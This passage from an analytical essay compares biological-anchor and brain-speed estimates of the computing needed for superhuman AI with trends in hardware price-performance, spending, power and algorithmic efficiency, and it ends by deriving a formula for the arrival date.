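To compare brain speeds with training totals, the table multiplies each speed by a billion seconds, as Cotra did for a lifetime of learning, and treats one instruction as one FLOP. Moravec, Sandberg, Bostrom and Carlsmith did not offer their figures as training estimates. The last two columns show how far each total is above the lowest, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and how long it would take to cover that distance if computing grew 2.5-fold a year. That is close to the rate in *Data Insights*, from the research institute Epoch AI, which put the doubling time of new AI computing capacity worldwide at nine months.

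| Estimate | FLOP per second to run | Total FLOP to train | Orders of magnitude above the lowest | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, brain mechanisms | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup>–10<sup>26</sup> | 0–4 | 0–10 |
| Moravec, retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 | 2.5 |
| Bostrom, synapses | 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup>–10<sup>26</sup> | 1–4 | 2.5–10 |
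| Sandberg, cortical columns | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 | 7.5 |
| Cotra, lifetime (5%) | – | 10<sup>28</sup> | 6 | 15 |
| Cotra, short horizon (20%) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>31</sup> | 9 | 23 |
| Cotra, genome (10%) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 11.5 | 29 |
| Cotra, medium horizon (30%) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 12.5 | 31 |
| Cotra, long horizon (15%) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>38</sup> | 16 | 40 |
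| Cotra, evolution (10%) | – | 10<sup>41</sup> | 19 | 48 |

The brain-speed estimates span four orders of magnitude, or ten years of growth. The medians of Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders, or 33 years. Even if each anchor counts only at its median, the middle 80% of her probability runs from about 10<sup>31</sup> to at least 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Covering that range would take at least 25 years at this rate of growth, so uncertainty about training alone makes the interval for the date longer than two decades.

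The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continued, growth by the same ten orders of magnitude would take 14 years.

All the estimates in the table are for matching people or transforming the economy, and superhuman AI may need more computing. How much more is unclear, but each extra factor of ten would add only 2.5 years at the table's rate. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, gave a reason to expect a modest gap. Machines improve unevenly, so one that reaches human level in its weakest field will probably already be vastly superhuman in most others.

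### Computing in 2026

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Companies often keep such figures private, so there may well have been larger runs. If growth has stayed at fivefold a year, the largest run by December 2026 would be around 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

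Computing clusters now also exceed the estimates of brain speed. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at low precision, so the site's peak is about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. That is roughly 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and slightly above the level that he thought had less than a one-in-ten chance of being too low. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken New Carlisle as the largest site, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By Epoch AI's figures, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

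A training run at these sites would still fall far short of most of Cotra's anchors. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. He expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for about three months would use roughly 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. That is a third of the lifetime anchor and less than a thousandth of the short-horizon one. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the anchors assume 2020 algorithms and researchers have since found ways to get more from each FLOP.

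The short-horizon anchor is still untested, because the largest known training run used only about 1/20,000 of the anchor's 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the anchor as ruled out because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having reached human level. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, not the length of task that a finished system can handle, and she allowed that skills learned over seconds might carry over to much longer tasks.

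### What it means that some estimates have been passed

Supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure by 2005. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku, at 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, had passed the top of both Bostrom's and Carlsmith's ranges, but superhuman AI did not follow.

The estimates may have been too low, as Sandberg's doubts about the retina and the Blue Brain figure suggest. But clusters now run faster than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, so an estimate of brain speed would have to be too low by a very large factor for speed still to be the obstacle. Memory is a more plausible obstacle. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough memory, and could move data quickly enough, to keep its processors busy, but real machines often fall short of this. The case for a shortage of computing is stronger for training. Training runs have passed the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of a human lifetime, but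 Cotra never expected that to suffice, and she had already discounted everything up to 10<sup>27</sup>. The known runs since 2020 therefore give little reason to change her distribution.

The second explanation is that the hardware is good enough but the software is missing. The simulated worm is good evidence for this, since a modern computer can easily handle 302 neurons, but researchers don't know enough about how those neurons work. Muehlhauser passed on a similar remark that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outside the laboratory. People also learn from far less experience than machines do. GPT-3 learned from a hundred lifetimes of text and AlphaStar from ten thousand lifetimes of play, which suggests that better learning methods exist, although evolution may have built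 some of the human advantage into the brain before birth.

A missing algorithm and an underestimate of the computing required can be the same shortfall, because the requirement depends on the software available at the time. If someone found a way for machines to learn as efficiently as a child, the requirement could fall from 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP towards 10<sup>24</sup> without any change in hardware. A forecaster who adds a delay for missing software to a training estimate that already assumes poor software counts the same problem twice.

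The brain may also be the wrong yardstick. Moravec remarked that the brain's very slow components limit the methods it can use, while computers can use fast processors to work in other ways. His figures show how much the comparison varies from task to task. Deep Blue matched the world chess champion with one-thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain. In ordinary calculation he rated a person at less than a millionth of a MIPS, fourteen orders of magnitude below that estimate. If the computing needed to match a person varies this much by task, no single figure can give the computing needed to surpass people in practically every field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected any use of biological estimates to date AI.

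The objection is weaker against using the brain to set limits. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation, and engineers who find better methods than biology's will need less. Karnofsky defended Cotra's method on this ground in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But the limits are far apart. The evolution anchor is more than fourteen orders of magnitude above the largest known training run, or about 36 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, and Cotra left a one-in-ten chance that the requirement is even higher.

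## Hardware progress and the cost of a first system

The amount of computing that a project can buy is the product of two factors:

computing bought = computing per dollar × dollars spent

Forecasters in the 1990s mostly projected price-performance and chose a budget by judgement. Since 2010, growth in spending has contributed more than cheaper hardware. Price-performance has risen at about the same average rate for sixty years, but if spending on AI kept growing at its recent rate, it would exceed world output within about ten years.

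### Sixty years of cheaper computing

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold every 5.7 years. Of the doubling times people used in 1998, eighteen months and two years were close to this long-run average, but twelve months was much too short.

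AI chips have kept to the same rate. Epoch AI divided the performance of all the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, and found growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster with only eighteen months of data could have concluded that progress had stopped or that it had sped up, depending on which months they had. Over the longer period from 2016 to 2025, the average growth was also 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, which is 37 times the performance per dollar.

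Epoch AI's measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score. Neural networks tolerate low precision, so their users have gained more than 49% a year. Chip prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google pays close to the manufacturing cost while Nvidia's customers pay a large margin. Removing that margin would be a one-time gain worth about two years of ordinary progress.

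### After clock speeds stopped rising

Until about 2005, much of the gain came from processors running faster, which every program could use. Intel's first microprocessor ran at less than a million cycles per second in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004. Top speeds less than doubled over the next twenty years.

Heat ended the rise. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt) times the square of the voltage times the number of cycles per second. For decades, engineers who halved a transistor's dimensions could also halve its capacitance and voltage and double its speed. This cut the power per transistor to a quarter (1/2 × 1/4 × 2). Four times as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the chip ran no hotter.

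But voltage could not keep falling. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. If the current in the "off" state has to be 100,000 times smaller than in the "on" state, the switch needs at least 0.3 volts. With less, it leaks too much current when off. Once the voltage stopped falling, halving the dimensions and doubling the speed left the power per transistor at 1/2 × 1 × 2, the same as before. A chip with four times as many transistors would have given off four times as much heat.

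Manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip. This helps only with work that can be split into parts, and Moravec distrusted the approach after his trouble with the Connection Machine. In the exchange that Hanson opened in 1998, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested adding specialised chips to an ordinary computer, as Deep Blue's builders had done. He guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips would give a good desktop machine Deep Blue's power. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes paid off and mentioned the graphics chips then appearing in personal computers, but he thought even their advantage might be brief. Their advantage lasted because neural networks consist mostly of large multiplications that thousands of small processors can share, and Nvidia's AI chips descend from those graphics chips.

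Two people who commented on Vinge's ideas in 1998 had anticipated this kind of turn. Alexander Chislenko warned that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is then the most exciting trend. He said they had extrapolated population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and had moved on to computer memory and speed. Sandberg asked what would happen if nanoscale components, which Moore's law seemed to predict for about 2020, were not ready until 2030. He didn't expect the industry to wait. Demand might weaken while programmers learned to use existing machines better, or companies might turn to massively parallel systems. By 2030 the industry might have changed so much that it no longer wanted the late technology.

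Chislenko was right about processor speed, which stalled seven years later. But computing per dollar kept growing because manufacturers did roughly what Sandberg had imagined. This is a reason to extrapolate computing per dollar rather than any particular way of improving it. Today, Chislenko's warning applies better to spending.

### Spending

Since 2024, new AI computing capacity has doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Growth was faster in 2023, when the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Better price-performance accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the recent annual growth, so spending must have risen about 1.7-fold a year.

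The 2023 surge in AI computing came almost entirely from higher spending. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips quadrupled from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of that year to $15.5 billion in the last, while a dollar bought hardly any more computing. Annual spending was $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

At the end of 2023, a forecaster who projected three more years of computing growth at sixfold a year would have predicted a 216-fold increase. Growth of 2.5-fold a year gives a 16-fold increase over the same period. The forecast would therefore have been too high by a factor of about 14, which is equivalent to almost three years of growth at the slower rate.

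Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI found signs of a slowdown that were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

Training runs have depended even more on money. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending. For the leading language models, computing has grown fivefold a year, and Epoch AI (2026) estimates that cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. The computing obtained per dollar has therefore grown only about 1.4-fold a year.

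| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Years to gain one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, all computers | Six decades | 1.5-fold | 5.7 |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold | 5.8 |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 2023 | About 6-fold | 1.3 |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| Computing to train leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 1.4 |
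| Cost of training them | Recent years | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |

The date therefore depends heavily on how long spending keeps rising. The largest training run in December 2026 probably uses 3.3 orders of magnitude less compute than Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Training runs would reach that anchor in about 2031 if their compute kept growing fivefold a year, in 2035 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and in 2045 if budgets stopped growing and only price-performance improved.

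### Why capacity to run agents has grown faster

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using other software. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of operations they could perform at 8-bit precision rose only 2.6-fold.

The two figures differ because the speed of a running model often depends on how fast the chip can fetch data, not on how fast it can do arithmetic. A language model produces text in short pieces, and for each one the chip must fetch the model's parameters and stored data about the text so far from memory. The processors often finish their arithmetic and wait for more data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore rates chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as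 by FLOP per second. Newer chips have gained more on this combined measure than on arithmetic alone. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can move data to and from memory) of the AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year.

This limit affects training less, because training processes many examples together and uses each parameter many times once the chip has fetched it. The 2.5-fold figure is therefore better for estimating when a developer could train a superhuman system, and the 4.6-fold figure for estimating how many copies could then run. Epoch AI expects the faster pace to slow. If memory is one reason why machines with the brain's raw speed can't do a brain's work, as Carlsmith's caveat allows, then FLOP is the wrong quantity to base forecasts on.

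### What could slow the growth

Spending looks likely to slow first. Vanguard, the investment company, puts capital spending by the largest data-centre companies at $97 billion in 2020, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's estimate that this spending is growing by about 70% a year at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, while their operating cash flow is growing by about 23%. If those trends continue, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

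The companies have turned to outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and FactSet (2026) describes a wider move to debt, new equity and leasing. Amazon's cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to early 2026, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30% (The Next Web, 2026). Borrowing can sustain the growth for a while, but lenders will want to see revenue that justifies it.

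Spending also cannot grow by 70% a year indefinitely. Starting from $777 billion in 2026, it would reach $157 trillion in 2036, more than the world now produces in a year. Financial analysts expect it to level off much sooner. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast of $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If they are right, and the share spent on chips stays the same, the amount of computing power sold each year will soon grow only as fast as price-performance. Each tenfold increase would then take nearly six years instead of two and a half.

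Memory is currently a tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI found that they used more than 90% of the world's output in 2025. When that share was small, AI companies could get more memory by outbidding other customers. Now almost all further growth depends on new production, and prices jumped in early 2026.

Electricity supply may expand more slowly than either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State, and the largest single sites draw close to one gigawatt. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that power generation and grids are barely keeping up. If the power available for AI doubles over the next four years while computing grows 2.5-fold a year, computing will increase 39-fold in that time, and energy efficiency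 will have to rise about twentyfold to support it. Efficiency would then have to double about every year, which is much faster than price-performance has improved.

The capacity of chip plants matters most if the computing requirement is high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, considered how many silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, human-level machines might need. They thought 100,000 would be easy to make by 2043 and a billion nearly impossible, especially if investors doubted the return. They gave a 46% chance that industry would expand chip and power production enough, assuming the necessary software and cheap hardware designs already existed.

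### How much headroom remains

There are few published estimates of how much further price-performance can improve. Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote his doctorate on transistor physics and possible ways around the 60-millivolt limit, including magnetic, photonic and quantum devices. He and Allyn-Feuer saw no real successor to the transistor. They expected the cost and energy efficiency of computing to improve by at most about a hundredfold in fifteen years, mostly through better chip design.

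Growth of two orders of magnitude in fifteen years is 36% a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for recent growth. The sixty-year trend would give 2.6 orders of magnitude in the same time, so even these sceptics predicted only a mild slowdown. Price-performance has so far risen slightly faster than their limit allows. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, it rose from 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second per dollar, a gain of 0.40 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.37 at their rate.

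Training budgets can grow perhaps another thousandfold. Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Its earlier paper *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* projected that the most expensive training run would pass $233 billion around 2040. That was about 1% of annual US output when the projection was made.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the next fifteen years. If a run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, costs $500 million, raising the budget to $233 billion adds 2.7 orders of magnitude, and cheaper computing adds two more. The result is about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, slightly above Cotra's short-horizon anchor and about a thousandth of the medium-horizon anchor. If the requirement is near the middle of Cotra's range, hardware and money alone would not meet it by about 2040, and better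 algorithms would also be needed.

### Moravec and Villa on who would pay

In 1998, Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of natural ones were cheaply available. He expected AI to arrive only with the $1,000 machines he had forecast. David Villa, another commentator, gave two reasons to spend the $20 million. First, success would prove that human-level machine intelligence is possible, which serious thinkers such as the physicist Roger Penrose doubted. Governments had already spent vastly more on testing theories in particle physics. Second, if a $20 million machine came close to human intelligence, one costing $30 million or $40 million might surpass it. That machine could then help improve its successors until very powerful minds were very cheap.

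Moravec replied that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because whoever bought the computer would also have to keep it "fed", and that too few people believed it would pay. He compared AI with atomic physics, which had received little support until the atomic bomb made it interesting to people in power. In the 1960s, governments had paid heavily for AI-like work on automatic translation and the management of nuclear war, but the computers were far too weak. Since then, he said, AI research had never had enough money for even one serious supercomputer. He hoped for a mass market for utility robots, which would attract investment "dwarfing any government program".

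Companies now spend far more than either man discussed. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion, or 1,750 times the price of Moravec's supercomputer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing has been roughly tripling each year. Much of this money pays for serving customers and running experiments, so it is not the price of a single system.

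Villa was right that people would pay large sums for machines that had not yet reached human level, though they did so more in hope of profit than because of scientific proof. Moravec was right that markets would supply the money, and his "hundreds of millions" matches the cost of a leading training run today. But the market was for software that runs in data centres, not for robots, and spending continued past the machine size he thought sufficient. New Carlisle's peak speed is more than ten million times his estimate for the brain.

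His error about budgets affects the predicted dates more than any error he made about chips. A budget 1,750 times larger buys 3.2 orders of magnitude more computing, the same gain as about eighteen years of progress in price-performance. A forecaster could not have predicted that larger budget from the record of chip prices.

### Building a system, running it and competing with a wage

Building a first system costs much more than the estimate for its final training run. Epoch AI's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars per run includes the cluster's cost only in proportion to the share of its working life that the run uses. If New Carlisle lasts four years, a three-month run on the whole site uses a sixteenth of its life, or about $2.2 billion of its cost. The developer must still finance a $35 billion site, or rent one from somebody who has, and pay for earlier experiments.

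The cost of running a system depends on how much computing it needs each second. The table shows this cost for several estimates of the brain's speed, at late 2025 prices. It treats each operation as an 8-bit one and spreads the price of the chips over four years of constant use. Real costs would be several times higher, because the table leaves out electricity, buildings and networking and assumes the chips always run at their peak.

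| Speed required, operations per second | Whose estimate | Price of the chips | Chip cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | Moravec | $570 | 2 cents |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | $5,700 | 16 cents |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | Top of Bostrom's and Carlsmith's ranges | $570,000 | $16 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | $570 million | $16,000 |
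| 10<sup>21</sup> | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | $5.7 billion | $160,000 |

A first superhuman system could exist at any of these prices. At $16,000 an hour, it would be too expensive for keeping a shop's accounts, but a drug company or a government might pay for a week of research that no person could do. Only a system that costs less per hour than a worker would replace people across the economy, and such a system could come years after the first.

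The length of that delay depends on how fast running costs fall. Cutting them from $16,000 to $25 an hour is a 640-fold reduction, which would take sixteen years with cheaper hardware alone at the long-run rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that hardware and better algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the reduction would take less than five years. They calculate that work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Epoch AI found an even faster recent decline, with the price of reaching a fixed level of performance dropping between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

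Customers may not receive all of the saving. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI models' output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In a shortage, suppliers can keep prices well above costs. More capable systems may also need much more computing than today's, so the price of the best system can rise even as the price of last year's abilities falls sharply.

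### The $25-an-hour estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that the cost of running human-level AI would fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent by 2043, assuming somebody had already invented the algorithms and a fast way to train them. This was one of ten probabilities they multiplied to get a 0.4% chance that, by 2043, machines could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. They took that criterion from the rules of the Open Philanthropy contest they wrote for.

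They estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. They judged computers to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and expected better hardware to close two of those five. The software would then have to work with a thousandth of the brain's computing power. They were very unsure how much computing power human-level AI would need, and gave an 80% chance that the amount was within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction.

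A simple calculation comes close to their answer. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on the brain estimate, its standard deviation is about 3.1 orders of magnitude. The requirement then has a 17% chance of being at least three orders of magnitude below that estimate.

If hardware gains 2.6 orders of magnitude, as the sixty-year trend would give, instead of two, the chance in the same calculation rises only to 22%. Lowering the brain estimate by five orders, to slightly above the 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, removes the whole shortfall and raises the chance to about 74%. The 16% is therefore mostly the result of an unusually high estimate of the brain's computing power, and much less of the pessimism about chips, which has better evidence behind it.

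Even if the 16% were right, it would not measure the chance that the hardware for superhuman AI exists by 2043, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that "expensive superhuman AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would fall short of their target. A machine that could outthink every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour to run would meet the definition of superhuman AI and still be too expensive for their target.

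### Whether cost is easier to predict than the date

The price of computing has been fairly predictable. Moravec expected 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second to cost $1,000 in the 2020s. At the end of 2025, AI chips with that peak speed cost about $570, or less than $300 in 1998 dollars. Even if the rest of the computer doubles the price, he was right about the decade. He was somewhat lucky, since part of the gain came from specialised chips and low-precision arithmetic, which he had not counted on.

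Spending has been much harder to predict, even over short periods. The Next Web reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. An error of that size shifts the date by only about five months if growth is 2.5-fold a year. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more. Epoch AI's earlier projection put the cost of the largest training run in 2025 at $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, which is consistent with its later estimate of hundreds of millions. But the projection assumed that the cost would then grow between 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year, and Epoch AI later measured past growth at 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold. At the measured rates, the largest run would cost $233 billion between 2030 and 2032, before the projection's 90% interval for reaching that cost begins in 2033.

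The cost of a superhuman system at today's prices is harder to predict than its date. At $500 million for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP of training. Training would cost $10 billion under Cotra's lifetime anchor, $10 trillion under the short-horizon anchor and $30,000 trillion under the medium-horizon anchor. A thousandfold error in the compute requirement changes this cost by the same factor, but shifts the date by only seven or eight years if computing grows 2.5-fold a year.

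But nobody will pay $30,000 trillion. If hardware is holding back superhuman AI, a developer will build the first system when its price falls to about what the richest project can afford, however much computing it needs. That price is plausibly between $1 billion, a little above the cost of a leading training run today, and $1 trillion, about what the biggest data-centre companies together expect to spend in 2027. This range spans three orders of magnitude, while the middle 80% of Cotra's estimate of the computing required spans at least ten. On this argument, a forecaster can say roughly what the first system will cost without knowing when it will arrive. But if the obstacle is a missing idea in software, the first system to use that idea might need only a small part of the computing that companies already own, and cost far less than $1 billion.

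## Software progress as a second unknown

Most hardware forecasts of the 1990s assumed that software would follow once machines were fast enough. Hanson and Duch objected that many problems in AI depend on a program's knowledge and structure, which faster chips would not improve. Duch's examples included representing complex knowledge, common sense, and time and space. He said that searching through possible moves was enough for chess, but that go was more complex and everyday thinking more complex still.

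Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious thought. Most human skill is unconscious, and he thought it took trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether AI would also acquire that knowledge as quickly as hardware improved, but Moravec only repeated that computing power determined the rate of progress. He pointed out to Duch that a mouse cannot reach human intelligence, although its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's. AI researchers had been working with about a hundred-millionth of the human brain's computing power.

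The mouse shows that human intelligence requires a certain amount of computing, but not that this amount is sufficient. Moravec was largely right about knowledge, since language models learn it from text during training and learn more when developers use more computing to train them. But this took learning methods that nobody had in 1998, and nobody could tell from a chart of computer speeds when they would be invented.

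### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, turned this objection into a general argument against dating AI from hardware. He wrote it as an imaginary conversation with Moravec in 1988. In his account, the date depends on three things:

- the computing available in each year, C(t)
- how much people know in each year about building minds, K(t)
- how much computing a mind requires at a given level of knowledge, R(K)

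AI becomes possible in the first year when C(t), the available computing power, is at least R(K(t)), the computing power required given K(t), what researchers know by then about building AI. Forecasters can plot C, which rises steadily, but they have no scale for R and know almost nothing about K. Yudkowsky concluded that ignorance of any one of the three is enough to make the date unpredictable.

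He illustrated the point with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the disaster, because nobody knows the minimum IQ today. Similarly, knowing how fast computing power grows doesn't help much in dating superhuman AI without knowing how much is required.

Yudkowsky argued that the brain does not show how much computing power AI requires, only how much evolution needed with its own methods. He was confident that a good design could manage with less, partly because chips, as Moravec had also noted, are so much faster than neurons. If matching a brain's computing power were enough, he argued, supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders. He expected the available computing power to meet the requirement eventually, because the requirement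 falls as knowledge accumulates, but he thought nobody could say when until shortly beforehand.

A forecaster who knows the computing requirement to within four orders of magnitude can still give a range of dates, so the argument is too strong if it means that partial ignorance is as bad as total ignorance. But the range has to allow for both the present size of the requirement and how much software progress will reduce it, and hardware data don't measure either.

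### Better than an unstated guess

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the attention to hardware. He argued that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few, so computing was the biggest source of change. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that even a constant number of researchers produces new algorithms every year.

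Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commissioned experiments on chess programs that help compare software and hardware progress. With modern software, a competitor could have won the 1995 computer championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to matter more. But software seems to matter more for matching the programs of 2015, because the old software gains so little from extra computing that it can hardly reach that level. Whether hardware or software matters more therefore depends on the level of performance a forecaster asks about, and nobody knows which chess level resembles superhuman AI.

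Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford to build transformative AI by brute-force training, without assuming that they will build it that way. By then somebody will probably have used that method or a cheaper one, so the estimated year is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and objected that the limit holds only if the brute-force method works at all. He expected a scaled-up GPT to stall not far beyond GPT-3. Language models have since kept improving as developers trained them with more computing, which favours Karnofsky's view, though developers also used new training methods.

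Karnofsky also thought an explicit model with doubtful inputs was better than what most people relied on, which was a feeling that such AI was nowhere close. That does not make the model precise. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. An 80% interval based on those figures would run from about 2036 to some time after 2100.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

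Yudkowsky said that nobody could graph knowledge of how to build minds. Researchers have since tried to graph one effect of that knowledge, the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The simplest method is to retrain newer systems to match an old one. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classifiers and found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

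Retraining large language models would cost too much, so researchers mostly compare models that companies have already released. One method tracks the least computing any model has used to reach a given score, but it can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training computing. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold.

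Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead used a statistical model to combine 1,324 scores, from 179 AI models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then compared Meta's Llama models within the same family, which share a training recipe, so the larger ones do better only because they used more computing. On average, multiplying computing by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural-log scale) added 0.168 points. The leading models had gained 0.297 points a year more than their extra computing could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e*<sup>1.77</sup> is about 6, so the computing needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

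The estimate of software progress depends heavily on the choice of Llama family. One family gives a fourfold improvement a year and another gives twentyfold. Including statistical error, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. An earlier one by Ho and others was threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about threefold and fourfold, including a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, and measures how quickly the compute needed to train a model falls once its level of capability has been reached. That rate matters more for how soon others can copy a system than for when the first one appears. Ho's own best guess, in the essay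 for Epoch AI, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though he warned that it might change from day to day.

### The date formula with software included

Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the gain from algorithms, so the yearly orders of magnitude from the two sources add up:

years to arrival = gap with today's algorithms ÷ (orders gained per year in physical computing + orders gained per year from algorithms)

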